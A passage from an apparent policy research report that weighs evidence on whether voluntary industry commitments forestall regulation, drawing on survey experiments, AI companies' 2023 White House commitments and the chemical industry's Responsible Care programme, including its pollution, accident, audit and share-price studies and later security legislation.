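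The accusation changed people's opinion of the firms. They thought self-regulation was less effective and were less inclined to believe that profit and environmental protection are compatible, but their demand for a law rose only slightly. Kolcava suggests that many had already made up their minds, since 44 per cent of the sample had named either plastic waste or car emissions as the most important environmental issue in Swiss politics. People on the political right, whose earlier views the accusation contradicted most, were more likely to respond by supporting a law.

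An industry therefore seems to run little short-term political risk when critics call its programme hollow. But the experiment did not test what happens when an accident exposes a weak promise, and reading one accusation in a survey is a much weaker experience than watching a factory burn on the news.

### Promises by AI companies

No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI companies' voluntary commitments reduce demand for a law. Leading developers made such commitments to the White House in 2023, covering product safety, security and public trust. Ipsos' *Are the latest AI safeguards enough?* reported a month later that most Americans supported the commitments, but that many did not trust technology companies to develop AI responsibly. The poll did not compare people who had heard of the commitments with people who had not, so it cannot show whether the commitments made anyone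 less keen on regulation.

In the nearest experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's environmental impact. The positive messages reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies. A company's pledge may not have the same effect, because people may question whether the company will keep it.

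*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on their public record and found an average of 52 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Going by Kolcava's results, publicising these scores would probably reduce trust in the companies more than it would increase demand for a law.

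Americans already prefer required government review of the most capable AI models to voluntary review, by 65 per cent to 22 in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group. Companies might still be able to forestall a law. The Audubon affiliates also began with strong support for strict laws, and a broad programme still changed many minds. The preference for government is also weaker in some other countries. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an experiment in seven countries, found that respondents on average favoured government authority over private authority, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

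Researchers disagree about whether trust is linked to support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trusting technology firms and supporting regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that people with high trust in AI itself may want less government intervention. Both findings are correlations, and trust in a company differs from trust in its product.

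When a company supports a binding rule, people may suspect that it is serving its own interests. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 per cent of 1,690 American adults thought that the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Another 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and a third were unsure. Yet 89 per cent supported making companies publish their safety-test results. Early acceptance may therefore earn a company little gratitude from the public, even when the public wants the rule.

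### What firms and inspectors did

Companies' conduct, as well as surveys, gives some evidence about forestalling. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett tested their model against state data on releases of toxic chemicals from 1988 to 1992, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that firms cut their releases more where the threat was greater, which is consistent with firms trying to keep environmentalists from lobbying. But states with many conservationists probably also have more demanding customers, neighbours and employees, who might push factories to clean up. Even if firms were responding to the threat of regulation, the data don't show that their response prevented a law.

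Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied individual firms rather than whole states. They followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 factories from 1989 to 1995, which included the years of the EPA's 33/50 programme on toxic chemicals. A firm's releases were about 0.3 per cent lower for each 1 per cent increase in local membership of the Sierra Club, an environmental group. The estimate is shaky because it met only the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

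Their evidence about inspectors is stronger. In an average year before the programme, inspectors visited 32 per cent of participants' factories and 25 per cent of other firms' factories. After it began, they visited 30 per cent of participants' factories and 28 per cent of the others. The share of factories facing enforcement actions, such as violation notices and lawsuits, rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent a year for participants and from 6.1 to 10.6 per cent for other firms.

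Participants were much larger companies than non-participants, so Innes and Sam controlled for size, industry, past pollution and compliance record. They estimated that by 1995 joining had reduced a factory's inspections by 26 to 37 per cent, depending on the statistical model, and its chance of an enforcement action by 44 per cent. They estimated separately that polluting less reduced inspections by about a further 6 per cent. The effect of joining was uneven, and for enforcement actions it was statistically clear only in 1992 and 1995.

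The EPA had said that joining would bring no relief from normal enforcement, but firms seem to have expected some anyway. A firm that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. Innes and Sam found no sign that firms joined to win over environmentally minded customers. That isn't surprising, since even a researcher needed some effort to find out who had joined.

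Voters could not name the programme's members, so the programme could not have made them lose interest in a law, and any reward had to come from officials. The firms gained lighter enforcement of existing laws. A firm can get this saving without persuading its competitors to join, but the saving is not the same as forestalling a new law. In any case, Congress had tightened the clean-air law in 1990, before the EPA sent out its first invitations.

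Dana and Nadler cite work by Lyon and Maxwell suggesting that some regulators may instead demand more from a company that advertises its environmental virtue, since it has shown that it can do more.

### From opinion to law

A fall in support matters to a company only if it changes what legislators do. The experiments leave out K, the cost of winning a law in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, because ticking a box in a survey takes no effort. Most people who want a law never lobby for it, so losing their support may change little. The results for activists and officials are therefore better evidence than those for the public, although officials also answered hypothetical questions rather than casting votes.

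Governments respond to public opinion to some extent. Kolcava cites research showing that citizens' preferences shape governments' agendas, including on the environment. But political institutions can block a proposal that most voters support. In 2020, Switzerland voted on the Responsible Business Initiative, which sought strict and binding rules based on the United Nations' principles for business (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer 2022, *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*). It won a narrow majority of votes but failed because most cantons rejected it. A survey showing majority support would not have predicted that result.

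Companies may prefer to spend money on local rather than national opinion. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (Kubinec and Mahajan, 2025) analysed political advertising on Facebook and Instagram and found that fossil-fuel interests aimed misleading climate messages at left-leaning communities where the industry had assets. It found comparatively little evidence of an attempt to shift opinion nationally. A company that fears losing a particular pipeline or refinery has good reason to concentrate on the people near it. Misleading advertising is not the same as restraint, and the study could not show whether the advertisements changed any decision, but it suggests that companies often try to forestall regulation locally.

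Real programmes also rarely achieve the breadth that moved opinion in the experiments, such as agreement by every company. The EPA invited 10,167 firms to join the 33/50 programme and 1,294 accepted, about one in eight. Those that joined were mostly big polluters and accounted for 59 per cent of the releases in 1990, so whether people would see such a programme as broad depends on whether they count firms or pollution.

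The surveys are weakest on what happens after a disaster. In April 2019 Malhotra gave JUUL, the maker of nicotine vaping devices, as an example of forestalling. The company had restricted shop sales of its sweet and fruity flavours, and he thought it was trying to head off a ban on all flavoured products or on all sales in shops. Later that year vaping was linked to an outbreak of serious lung injuries, which investigators traced mainly to cannabis products and not to JUUL's. Alarm about teenage vaping was also growing. In January 2020 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would act against flavoured cartridges other than tobacco and menthol from any manufacturer. JUUL had acted largely alone, so the experiments would have predicted little protection even without the outbreak and the alarm about teenagers. No survey has tested whether a promise by the whole industry would have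 protected it better.

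## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants safer or cleaner?

Responsible Care came closer than JUUL did to the industry-wide restraint that changed minds in Malhotra's experiments. The main American chemical trade association required all its members to take part. Members were only about a tenth of the country's chemical firms but owned about a third of the plants that had to report toxic releases. American firms adopted the program after Bhopal, and no law required it, so its record is mainly evidence about whether firms that promise restraint do less harm.

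Researchers have found no sign that Responsible Care members cut pollution faster than comparable firms, and some evidence that they polluted more. One study found that membership prevented most accidents, but that result depends on strong assumptions. Independent audits, which began in 2005, had no measurable effect on pollution or accidents.

### From Seveso to Bhopal

The programme began in Canada. In July 1976 a chemical plant at Seveso, Italy, released a cloud of dioxin. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), which dates the accident to 1977, describes it as the first of several widely reported accidents that undermined confidence in the industry and led to demands for stricter regulation. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association responded in 1979 with a one-page, non-binding statement of good intentions.

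Dow Canada's surveys in the early 1980s gave it evidence that it could not protect its reputation alone. People living within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about Dow, while people farther away judged the company by the industry. Even so, only a dozen companies signed the statement in 1983, after the extent of contamination at Love Canal, a neighbourhood beside a chemical dump in New York State, had become clearer. Several others balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement to decide whether a company had taken proper care before an accident.

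In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) puts the deaths in the thousands, and *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran) puts them at 20,000. Estimates vary partly because people went on dying from the effects of the gas for years. Canadian producers had made their first promise, the statement, before Bhopal. Their association made it a condition of membership only after the disaster, in the same year, hoping to forestall restrictive laws.

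American producers followed a few years later. Union Carbide had another leak in the mid-1980s, at Institute, West Virginia. In industry polls, favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

### A velvet glove

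American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and how carefully suppliers and customers handled chemicals. They prescribed procedures rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

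Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the firm had to check. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Unlike the nuclear industry's peer-review institute, the association had no government regulator backing it. The Canadian association was a little tougher, and once asked a member to leave for neglecting its public outreach.

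Members had promised to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, an advocacy organisation, tested that promise by telephoning 192 member plants with nine questions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58 per cent responded and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the plants called. When the group tried again in 1998, two years after the association had introduced voluntary peer review, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already identified collective-action problems in the programme.

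### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox asked whether a programme without penalties could still change what firms did. Executives might shame laggards at meetings, spread new values or share good methods. But poor performers might join to improve their reputation and then do little.

They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register of the chemicals that factories release, for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. A pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, so they weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Their weights came from the size of spill that a firm must report, which is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant would normally release:

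relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for the plant's size, line of business and year

The average of this figure across a firm's plants shows whether the firm is dirtier than its peers, and a fall from one year to the next counts as improvement.

Firms that joined were larger, better known and more specialised in chemicals than non-members. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 members' relative emissions improved more slowly than those of non-members. Members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning the attention of activists and neighbours towards the firms outside it.

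The evidence that members improved more slowly than other firms is weaker than the evidence that the programme brought no benefit. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the programme's effect only from firms that joined or left partway through, and few did. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The output data that King and Lenox used to track each plant's size are another problem. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

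Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also tried to account for firms choosing whether to join. If firms that find it hard to cut pollution join for the good publicity, a plain comparison makes the programme look worse than it is. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. In their example, local pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey may give Dow a reason to join, which brings its Louisiana plant into the programme too, but that pressure would not by itself clean up the Louisiana plant. This approach cannot work for a firm with only one plant, so for the full sample they used other instruments, such as whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

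The version they published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, and its pollution relative to plant size by 15.1 per cent. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of that decline.

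An earlier version, with 2,735 plants, produced a smaller estimate that was not statistically significant, with a likely range from a 2 per cent reduction in pollution relative to size to a 12 per cent increase. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but even a 2 per cent reduction would be a very small benefit for a programme with more than 100 required practices. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not make it cheaper to clean up its plants in Louisiana. If such lessons spread, the estimates could be wrong, although statistical checks by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign of this.

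In the earlier version, Responsible Care's effect was worst at plants that had been relatively clean. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that cleaner plants were more likely to use membership as a substitute for cutting pollution further, while the dirtiest plants may have felt some pressure or learned from other members.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also compared accidents at 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms from 1988 to 2001. They counted work-related accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital, 304 in all. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. Yet Finger and Gamper-Rabindran concluded that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent.

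The reversal comes from their estimate of how dangerous the members' plants would have been without the programme. In simplified form, their model has two parts:

a firm joins if α₁Z + α₂X > ε

a plant has an accident if β₁R + β₂X > ν

R is 1 if the plant's owner is a member and 0 otherwise. X stands for recorded features such as the plant's size, its pollution and its past safety inspections. The terms ε and ν stand for everything not in the data. If the hidden features that lead a firm to join also make its plants more dangerous, ε and ν are correlated, and comparing members with non-members directly makes the programme look worse than it is. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated a correlation of 0.29, which implies that members were more accident-prone in ways the records did not capture.

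To separate the programme's effect from these hidden dangers, they needed a factor, Z, that affects membership but does not directly affect accidents. They used hazardous air pollutants as a share of a firm's toxic releases. The law already required firms to install equipment to control these pollutants, so a firm with a high share could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and had reason to join for the publicity. They argued that the share should not directly affect accidents because equipment that burns or absorbs fumes has little to do with guard rails or pressure controls, and because separate agencies regulate pollution and workplace safety.

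Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of firms with a high share join, against 40 per cent of firms with a low share, and that plants in the first group have 0.6 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants than otherwise similar plants in the second. If the share affects accidents only through membership, the extra 20 percentage points of firms that joined must account for the whole difference, so membership must prevent 3 accidents a year per 100 member plants. The calculation also multiplies any error by five, so if high-share firms run slightly safer processes for some unrelated reason, the programme would appear to have a large benefit.

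| Accidents a year per 100 plants | All accidents | Process-safety accidents and breaches related to the codes | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at other plants | 1.12 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Recorded at member plants | 1.59 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| Estimated for members without the programme | 4.31 | 6.70 | 1.10 |
| Estimated for members with the programme | 1.32 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Estimated reduction | 2.99 | 5.75 | 0.60 |

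The estimated accident rates for members without the programme are hard to believe. The overall rate, 4.31, is nearly four times the rate recorded at other plants. It implies that the programme prevented about 237 accidents at member plants, which actually had about 126. The estimate in the second column is even higher, at 6.70, although it covers only a subset of all accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated each column separately, and the contradiction suggests that neither figure is precise. The reductions in the first two columns are significant only at the 10 per cent level, a weak standard, and the reduction in fatal accidents is not significant.

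The study's slides and the paper published in 2013 give the same main figures. The paper also matched member plants with similar plants outside the programme, which gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents for every 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Matching cannot allow for unrecorded differences between plants, but it doesn't need the hazardous-pollutant share. The slides put the savings at between $180 million and $800 million a year across the 1,037 member plants, assuming $26 million of property damage for each accident. The matching estimate corresponds to the lower end.

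Li and colleagues doubted that a higher share of hazardous pollutants, which Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used as their instrument, made firms more likely to join. They expected firms that already had to pay for pollution equipment to be less willing to pay for a voluntary programme. In a 2017 appendix to *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, they ran a similar model on data from 1995 to 2010. Up to 2004, firms with a higher share were less likely to be members, the opposite of the original finding, and membership had no statistically clear effect on accidents. From 2005 to 2010, membership appeared to reduce accidents, but the effect was again statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. The share also had almost no connection with membership in that period, so the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about the hidden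 factors.

The later data omit most of the original study's early years, so they do not refute it. Li and colleagues think that the programme may have reduced accidents while Bhopal was still recent, and that other firms may then have caught up. Membership may have prevented some accidents in the early years, but probably far fewer than 69 per cent.

### Why safety and pollution might differ

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible reason why the same programme might improve safety but not pollution. Preventing accidents can reduce a firm's liability and insurance costs, and workers want safe plants for their own protection. Much of the improvement can come from managers paying attention, which requires little spending. Under Responsible Care, chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and leading firms could press laggards at quarterly regional meetings. Plants also had to audit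 their own safety, which could alert managers to errors.

Cutting pollution often requires a firm to redesign its process or buy treatment equipment. Some chemicals in the federal register had no legal limits, so a firm might gain nothing by releasing less of them. An explosion also makes the news, while a slow release of solvent usually does not, so a firm worried about its industry's reputation has more reason to prevent the explosion.

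However, the studies' different methods could partly explain the contrast. The accident study relies on firms that joined because the pollution code would cost them little, while the pollution study relies mainly on firms that joined for other reasons. Joining may have affected the two sets of firms differently.

The accident data also provide little evidence about the risk of another Bhopal. They count a fall that kills one worker the same as a fire that kills several, and catastrophes are too rare to show up in fourteen years of records. Better management might reduce both routine accidents and catastrophes, but a firm could have an excellent record on falls and still neglect the valves that hold back a toxic gas.

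### Adding outside auditors

King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this probably needs inspections by informed outsiders and sanctions for members that fall short. Canadian producers introduced outside verification in 1994. By 1999 they had cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 per cent from the 1992 level, although Moffet and colleagues note that government reporting rules and legal limits on some chemicals also contributed.

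American members moved more slowly. The peer reviews that began in 1996 checked whether a firm had suitable management systems, not whether it obeyed the law or how much it released. In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. Accredited firms audited members' headquarters and plants from 2005, every member had to finish the first round by the end of 2007, and certificates lasted three years (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*). The auditors certified that a firm had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions or accidents.

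Researchers could compare how member plants changed once audits began with how other chemical plants changed over the same years, so that an industry-wide trend would not count as an effect of the audits. In their 2018 paper, Li and colleagues did this for accidents at 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect.

Accidents had become so rare, though, that this test could easily have missed a real benefit. The 2014 version of the study covered 150 accidents over sixteen years. Member plants had about 55 of them, or 0.81 a year per 100 plants. In the larger sample in the appendix, the estimated effect of certification on this rate was an increase of 0.09, with a likely range from a reduction of about 0.5 to an increase of about 0.6. Auditors could therefore have prevented roughly half of the members' accidents without the study detecting it.

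The evidence on pollution is firmer, because plants report their releases every year whether or not anything has gone wrong. Vidovic and colleagues (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. The 2013 draft of that study found that members polluted more than other plants throughout, while emissions fell in both groups. Both versions stop in 2010, so they cover only the first two rounds of audits.

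The audits may have changed so little partly because they checked procedures. Another possible reason is that the law had come to require other chemical firms to do most of what members had promised. The draft cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002.

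## Did Responsible Care spare the chemical industry new laws and investor losses?

Responsible Care could have protected the chemical industry's reputation and held off stricter laws without making plants cleaner. It seems to have reassured investors, because in the 1990s an accident at one chemical firm no longer lowered other firms' share prices, as it had in the years after Bhopal. The programme did not prevent new laws. Congress passed one statute on chemical hazards before the programme began and another the year after members ratified it. It is much harder to say whether those laws would have been stricter without the programme.

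Nearly all of this evidence concerns self-regulation after a disaster. The exception is security against terrorism, where chemical makers came to support a binding rule even though no attack on an American chemical plant had forced one.

### What one firm's accident cost the others

Barnett and King measured spillover, the loss one firm's accident causes other firms, for 735 listed firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. They searched newspapers for fires, explosions and leaks and found 359 events. After they dropped irrelevant events, such as chlorine burns at swimming pools, and those with incomplete reports, 123 remained. They then removed 15 accidents that hurt nobody, 15 that coincided with other news about the firm, and Bhopal, which was too extreme to compare with the rest. The remaining 92 accidents injured three or four employees on average, and about a quarter of them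 killed someone.

For each firm, they used share prices from roughly the year before an accident to estimate how its shares normally moved with the market:

expected return = a + b × market return

The abnormal return is a share's actual return minus its expected return, added up over the five days after the accident. Suppose a firm's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market rises by 1 per cent over the five days, the shares' expected return is 1.2 per cent. If they fall by 0.5 per cent instead, the abnormal return is −1.7 per cent.

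| Period | Average loss to other firms in the same line of business | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–84) | 0.3% | 4% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–89) | 1.1% | 17% |
| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | close to zero | 79% |

The firms that had the accidents lost about 1.0 per cent on average over the whole period. In the late 1980s, a competitor's accident cost a firm about as much, roughly 1.1 per cent, or $110 million for a chemical company worth $10 billion.

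The estimate for the years before Bhopal is shaky because it rests on 4 per cent of the data, or about four accidents if each accounts for a similar number of observations. The fall after 1989 is better supported because it compares roughly 16 accidents with more than 70. But chemical shares tend to move together in any given week, so the study's 30,751 observations contain much less information than the same number of independent observations would.

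### Why members paid for a benefit that everyone shared

When another firm had an accident, shares in Responsible Care members fell about as much as shares in non-members. Before the programme began, other firms' shares fell about 0.8 percentage points more after an accident at a member of the trade association than after one at a non-member. This extra loss disappeared after 1989. Barnett and King found no significant sign that the programme had helped the industry in any other way once they allowed for that change.

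They suggest that members had become better at explaining themselves. The programme's first code required plants to tell their neighbours about risks, and firms gave thousands of plant tours. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his old fears, though he didn't expect industry to always be safe. The association also improved its emergency centre, which put fire crews in touch with experts on the chemicals they were facing. People who already know that a plant handles dangerous materials and has plans for a leak learn little new from a small one.

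This would explain how a programme that did not make members cleaner could still help them. But Barnett and King did not measure how much any firm communicated, so the explanation is a plausible guess. It is also less reassuring for the public than for shareholders, because firms have less reason to press a careless competitor to improve if outreach spares the industry the losses that accidents used to cause.

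This result seems to give firms a strong incentive to free ride. Members made up about a sixth of the firms whose share prices Barnett and King tracked, but accidents at members made up about three-quarters of the data. When members handled their accidents better, firms that paid no dues and followed no codes gained too. Prakash (1999), in *A new‐institutionalist perspective on ISO 14000 and Responsible Care*, argued that firms join such programmes only if the benefits they can keep to themselves exceed the costs that fall on them alone. Protection that every competitor shares is not such a benefit.

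Size may explain why some firms paid anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one company spends $3 million a year on better communication and this saves the industry $50 million. A company with a tenth of the industry's value gets $5 million of the saving, so it gains even if nobody else contributes. A company with a hundredth gets $0.5 million and does better to stay out. Nash notes in *Industry Codes of Practice* that a few very large firms dominated the chemical, oil and forestry industries, all of which adopted codes. Large firms could also press their suppliers to take part, since chemical companies buy much of what other chemical companies make. Barnett and King found only anecdotal evidence of this pressure.

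### Other reasons why investors might have calmed down

Investors may have forgotten about Bhopal. Barnett and King added the number of days since the disaster to their model, and it made no significant difference. This test is not very powerful, because time since Bhopal and time since the programme began rise together. In a better test, which compared accidents within the same year, when memories of Bhopal were equally old, spillovers were still smaller from accidents at programme members. Fading memory could explain that result only if investors had associated Bhopal mainly with the large, well-known companies that belonged to the association, which is possible, since Union Carbide was one of them.

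The new laws are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the late 1980s investors could reasonably fear that the next accident would bring an expensive statute. Congress passed one in 1990, so later accidents gave investors less new information about future regulation. Because the law and the programme began only about a year apart, comparing share prices before and after 1989 cannot separate their effects. Comparing accidents within the same year helps here too, but investors may have thought that accidents at the biggest companies were most likely to prompt a law.

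It is also unclear whether the losses lasted. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995), in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*, followed chemical shares for 20 trading days after the news of Bhopal. They separated firms that used isocyanates, the type of chemical that leaked, from other chemical makers.

| | Abnormal return by day 10 | Abnormal return by day 20 |
|---|---|---|
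| Union Carbide | −32% | −26% |
| Other firms using isocyanates | −2.7% | +1.1% |
| Other chemical firms | −1.7% | +0.2% |

A month after the worst industrial accident in history, shareholders in Union Carbide's competitors had no measurable loss. Kalra and colleagues think investors first marked the shares down because they were uncertain what the disaster would mean, then regained confidence as the facts became clearer. Barnett and King tracked share prices for only five days after much smaller accidents, so some of the losses they found may have disappeared in the same way. Responsible Care would then have spared shareholders a brief fall in share prices rather than a lasting loss. Barnett and King take no position on whether effects this small led firms to create the programme, but they think firms feared a larger accident.

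### Firms that had disclosed before the disaster

Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, also found that Bhopal lowered the share prices of other chemical firms. But firms that had disclosed more about the environment in their financial reports before the disaster lost less than firms that had disclosed little.

Investors reacted similarly when Congress amended the Superfund law on toxic waste sites in 1986. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* found some evidence that chemical firms with fuller environmental disclosures lost less market value, while firms with greater exposure to clean-up costs lost more.

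Investors may have taken disclosure as a sign that a firm was already preparing for the costs of new laws. However, firms that disclose more may also be better run or have less to hide, in which case a careless firm would not protect its share price by writing a longer report. If the gain was real, it went to the firm that disclosed, so free riding would not have discouraged disclosure. But the gain came in the days after bad news, and the recovery that Kalra and colleagues found suggests that it may have been brief.

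### The laws that passed anyway

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, part of the 1986 Superfund amendments, set up local committees to plan for chemical emergencies and made plants disclose the hazardous chemicals they stored. It also created the Toxics Release Inventory, which the studies of members' pollution used. Chemical makers had started reaching out to their neighbours soon after Bhopal, but they had not yet adopted the full Responsible Care programme, so the act is not evidence that the programme failed.

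The Clean Air Act amendments of November 1990 are a fairer test. They gave the EPA power to write rules for preventing accidental releases, required OSHA to write a rule to protect workers, and created an independent board to investigate chemical accidents. OSHA's 1992 rule on process safety required plants to analyse the hazards of their processes, write down operating procedures and investigate dangerous incidents. The EPA issued its rule, the Risk Management Program, in 1996.

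Defenders of the programme can reply that the laws might have been harsher, for example by banning particular chemicals or making plants replace dangerous processes. The 1990 accident provisions instead resemble the industry's own codes. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, put the provisions and Responsible Care in the same category because both try to change how firms manage themselves. The industry may have persuaded legislators to copy an approach it already found tolerable.

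Regulators had their own reasons to choose this form of regulation, though. Chemical plants differ so much that a single technical standard would suit few of them, and serious accidents are too rare for an inspector to judge a plant by its accident record. The law's growing overlap with the programme's activities may mean that the programme failed to hold back the law, or that it showed legislators what firms could afford, as in Denicolò's model.

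Comparing industries with and without codes would not show whether codes like Responsible Care prevent new laws. Nash suggests that codes serve mainly to deflect regulation, and notes that they appeared only where the public distrusted an industry or customers demanded them. The pharmaceutical industry saw no need for one, because people feel the benefits of medicines directly. Industries with codes would therefore probably face more new laws than industries without them, even if every code prevented some.

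Partridge, a philosopher who sat on Responsible Care's Public Advisory Panel from 1994 until its last meeting in 2001, gives a critic's account of the programme in *Corporate Self-Regulation*. He recalls industry leaders saying in the 1980s that if they did not clean up, the government would do it for them. He was impressed by many plant managers and by the figures he saw on accidents and releases. But the panel heard from outside sources that, after Republicans won Congress in 1994, industry officials had virtually written a revision of the Clean Water Act in private meetings. He concluded that the industry still needed government regulation, partly because a legal minimum stops companies from competing by lowering their standards.

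Partridge also suspects that the panel was window dressing to ward off regulation. The association had promised its members a decision on the panel's future in mid-November 2000, after the presidential election. It closed the panel in December, days after the Supreme Court settled the election in favour of George W. Bush. The timing fits his suspicion but is weak evidence, because the association had been cutting back the panel's meetings since 1997, and Partridge admits that he can only speculate about its reasons. The association's lobbying is better evidence of how it regarded new laws, and chemical-plant security is the clearest example.

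### Plant security after September 2001

After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill to make high-risk chemical plants assess their weaknesses and consider safer chemicals and processes. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in July 2002. The chemical industry lobbied against it, and the full Senate never voted on it.

Meanwhile the industry wrote its own rules. In October 2002 a spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that Responsible Care had a new mandatory security programme with third-party verification, which the original codes had lacked. The programme may have helped to stop the bill, but so may the lobbying, and the Republicans' victory in that November's Senate elections ended any remaining chance of passing it.

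Within a few years the American Chemistry Council was supporting a federal law. Its members had already paid for security under their own code, so a law would mainly burden companies that had not. In 2006 Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to regulate high-risk plants, and the department began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards the following year. The council's support for the law is the chemical industry's best example of accepting regulation early. The rule was also milder than the 2002 bill. Congress barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking any particular measure, so officials could not tell a company to give up a dangerous chemical.

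According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the congressional watchdog GAO, the programme covered about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities. Each had to write a plan that met 18 performance standards, such as those for fences, access and computer security, and inspectors aimed to visit every two years. The government also checked about 500,000 workers and unescorted visitors against its terrorist watchlist and found 13 on it. The checks cost about $500,000 a year.

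Companies could build fences without a law, but they could not search the watchlist. The rule provided for that search, which no voluntary code could do, and this helps to explain why companies wanted it. But they wanted it to stay narrow. When Congress renewed the programme in 2020, the ILTA, which represents companies that store liquids in bulk, welcomed the renewal and reported that it had fought off attempts to extend the programme beyond terrorism.

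In July 2023 Congress let the programme expire. The House had voted almost unanimously to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Chemical distributors complained that Congress had left plants to face security threats "on their own", according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. The American Chemistry Council had resisted a law in 2002, but its *Congress Must Act* urges legislators to restore the programme and points out that Congress had renewed it four times before.

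Congress had not restored the chemical security programme by September 2026, when GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security's active staff for chemical security had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year. The department still offered voluntary help but had cut most of its visits to plants. Representatives of six companies and three associations told GAO that losing the watchlist checks was their most serious security problem. They also missed being able to discuss weaknesses frankly with officials without fear of punishment. Nine interviews cannot represent a whole industry, and GAO chose the companies partly on officials' recommendations, but the answers agree with what the associations have told Congress. GAO recommended that the department offer voluntary checks. The department refused, saying it no longer had the legal framework that the old programme had relied on.

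An industry that accepts a modest rule cannot count on the rule lasting. The companies that had complied lost the government's help, and competitors that had spent less on security no longer had to catch up.

### The accident-prevention rule in 2026

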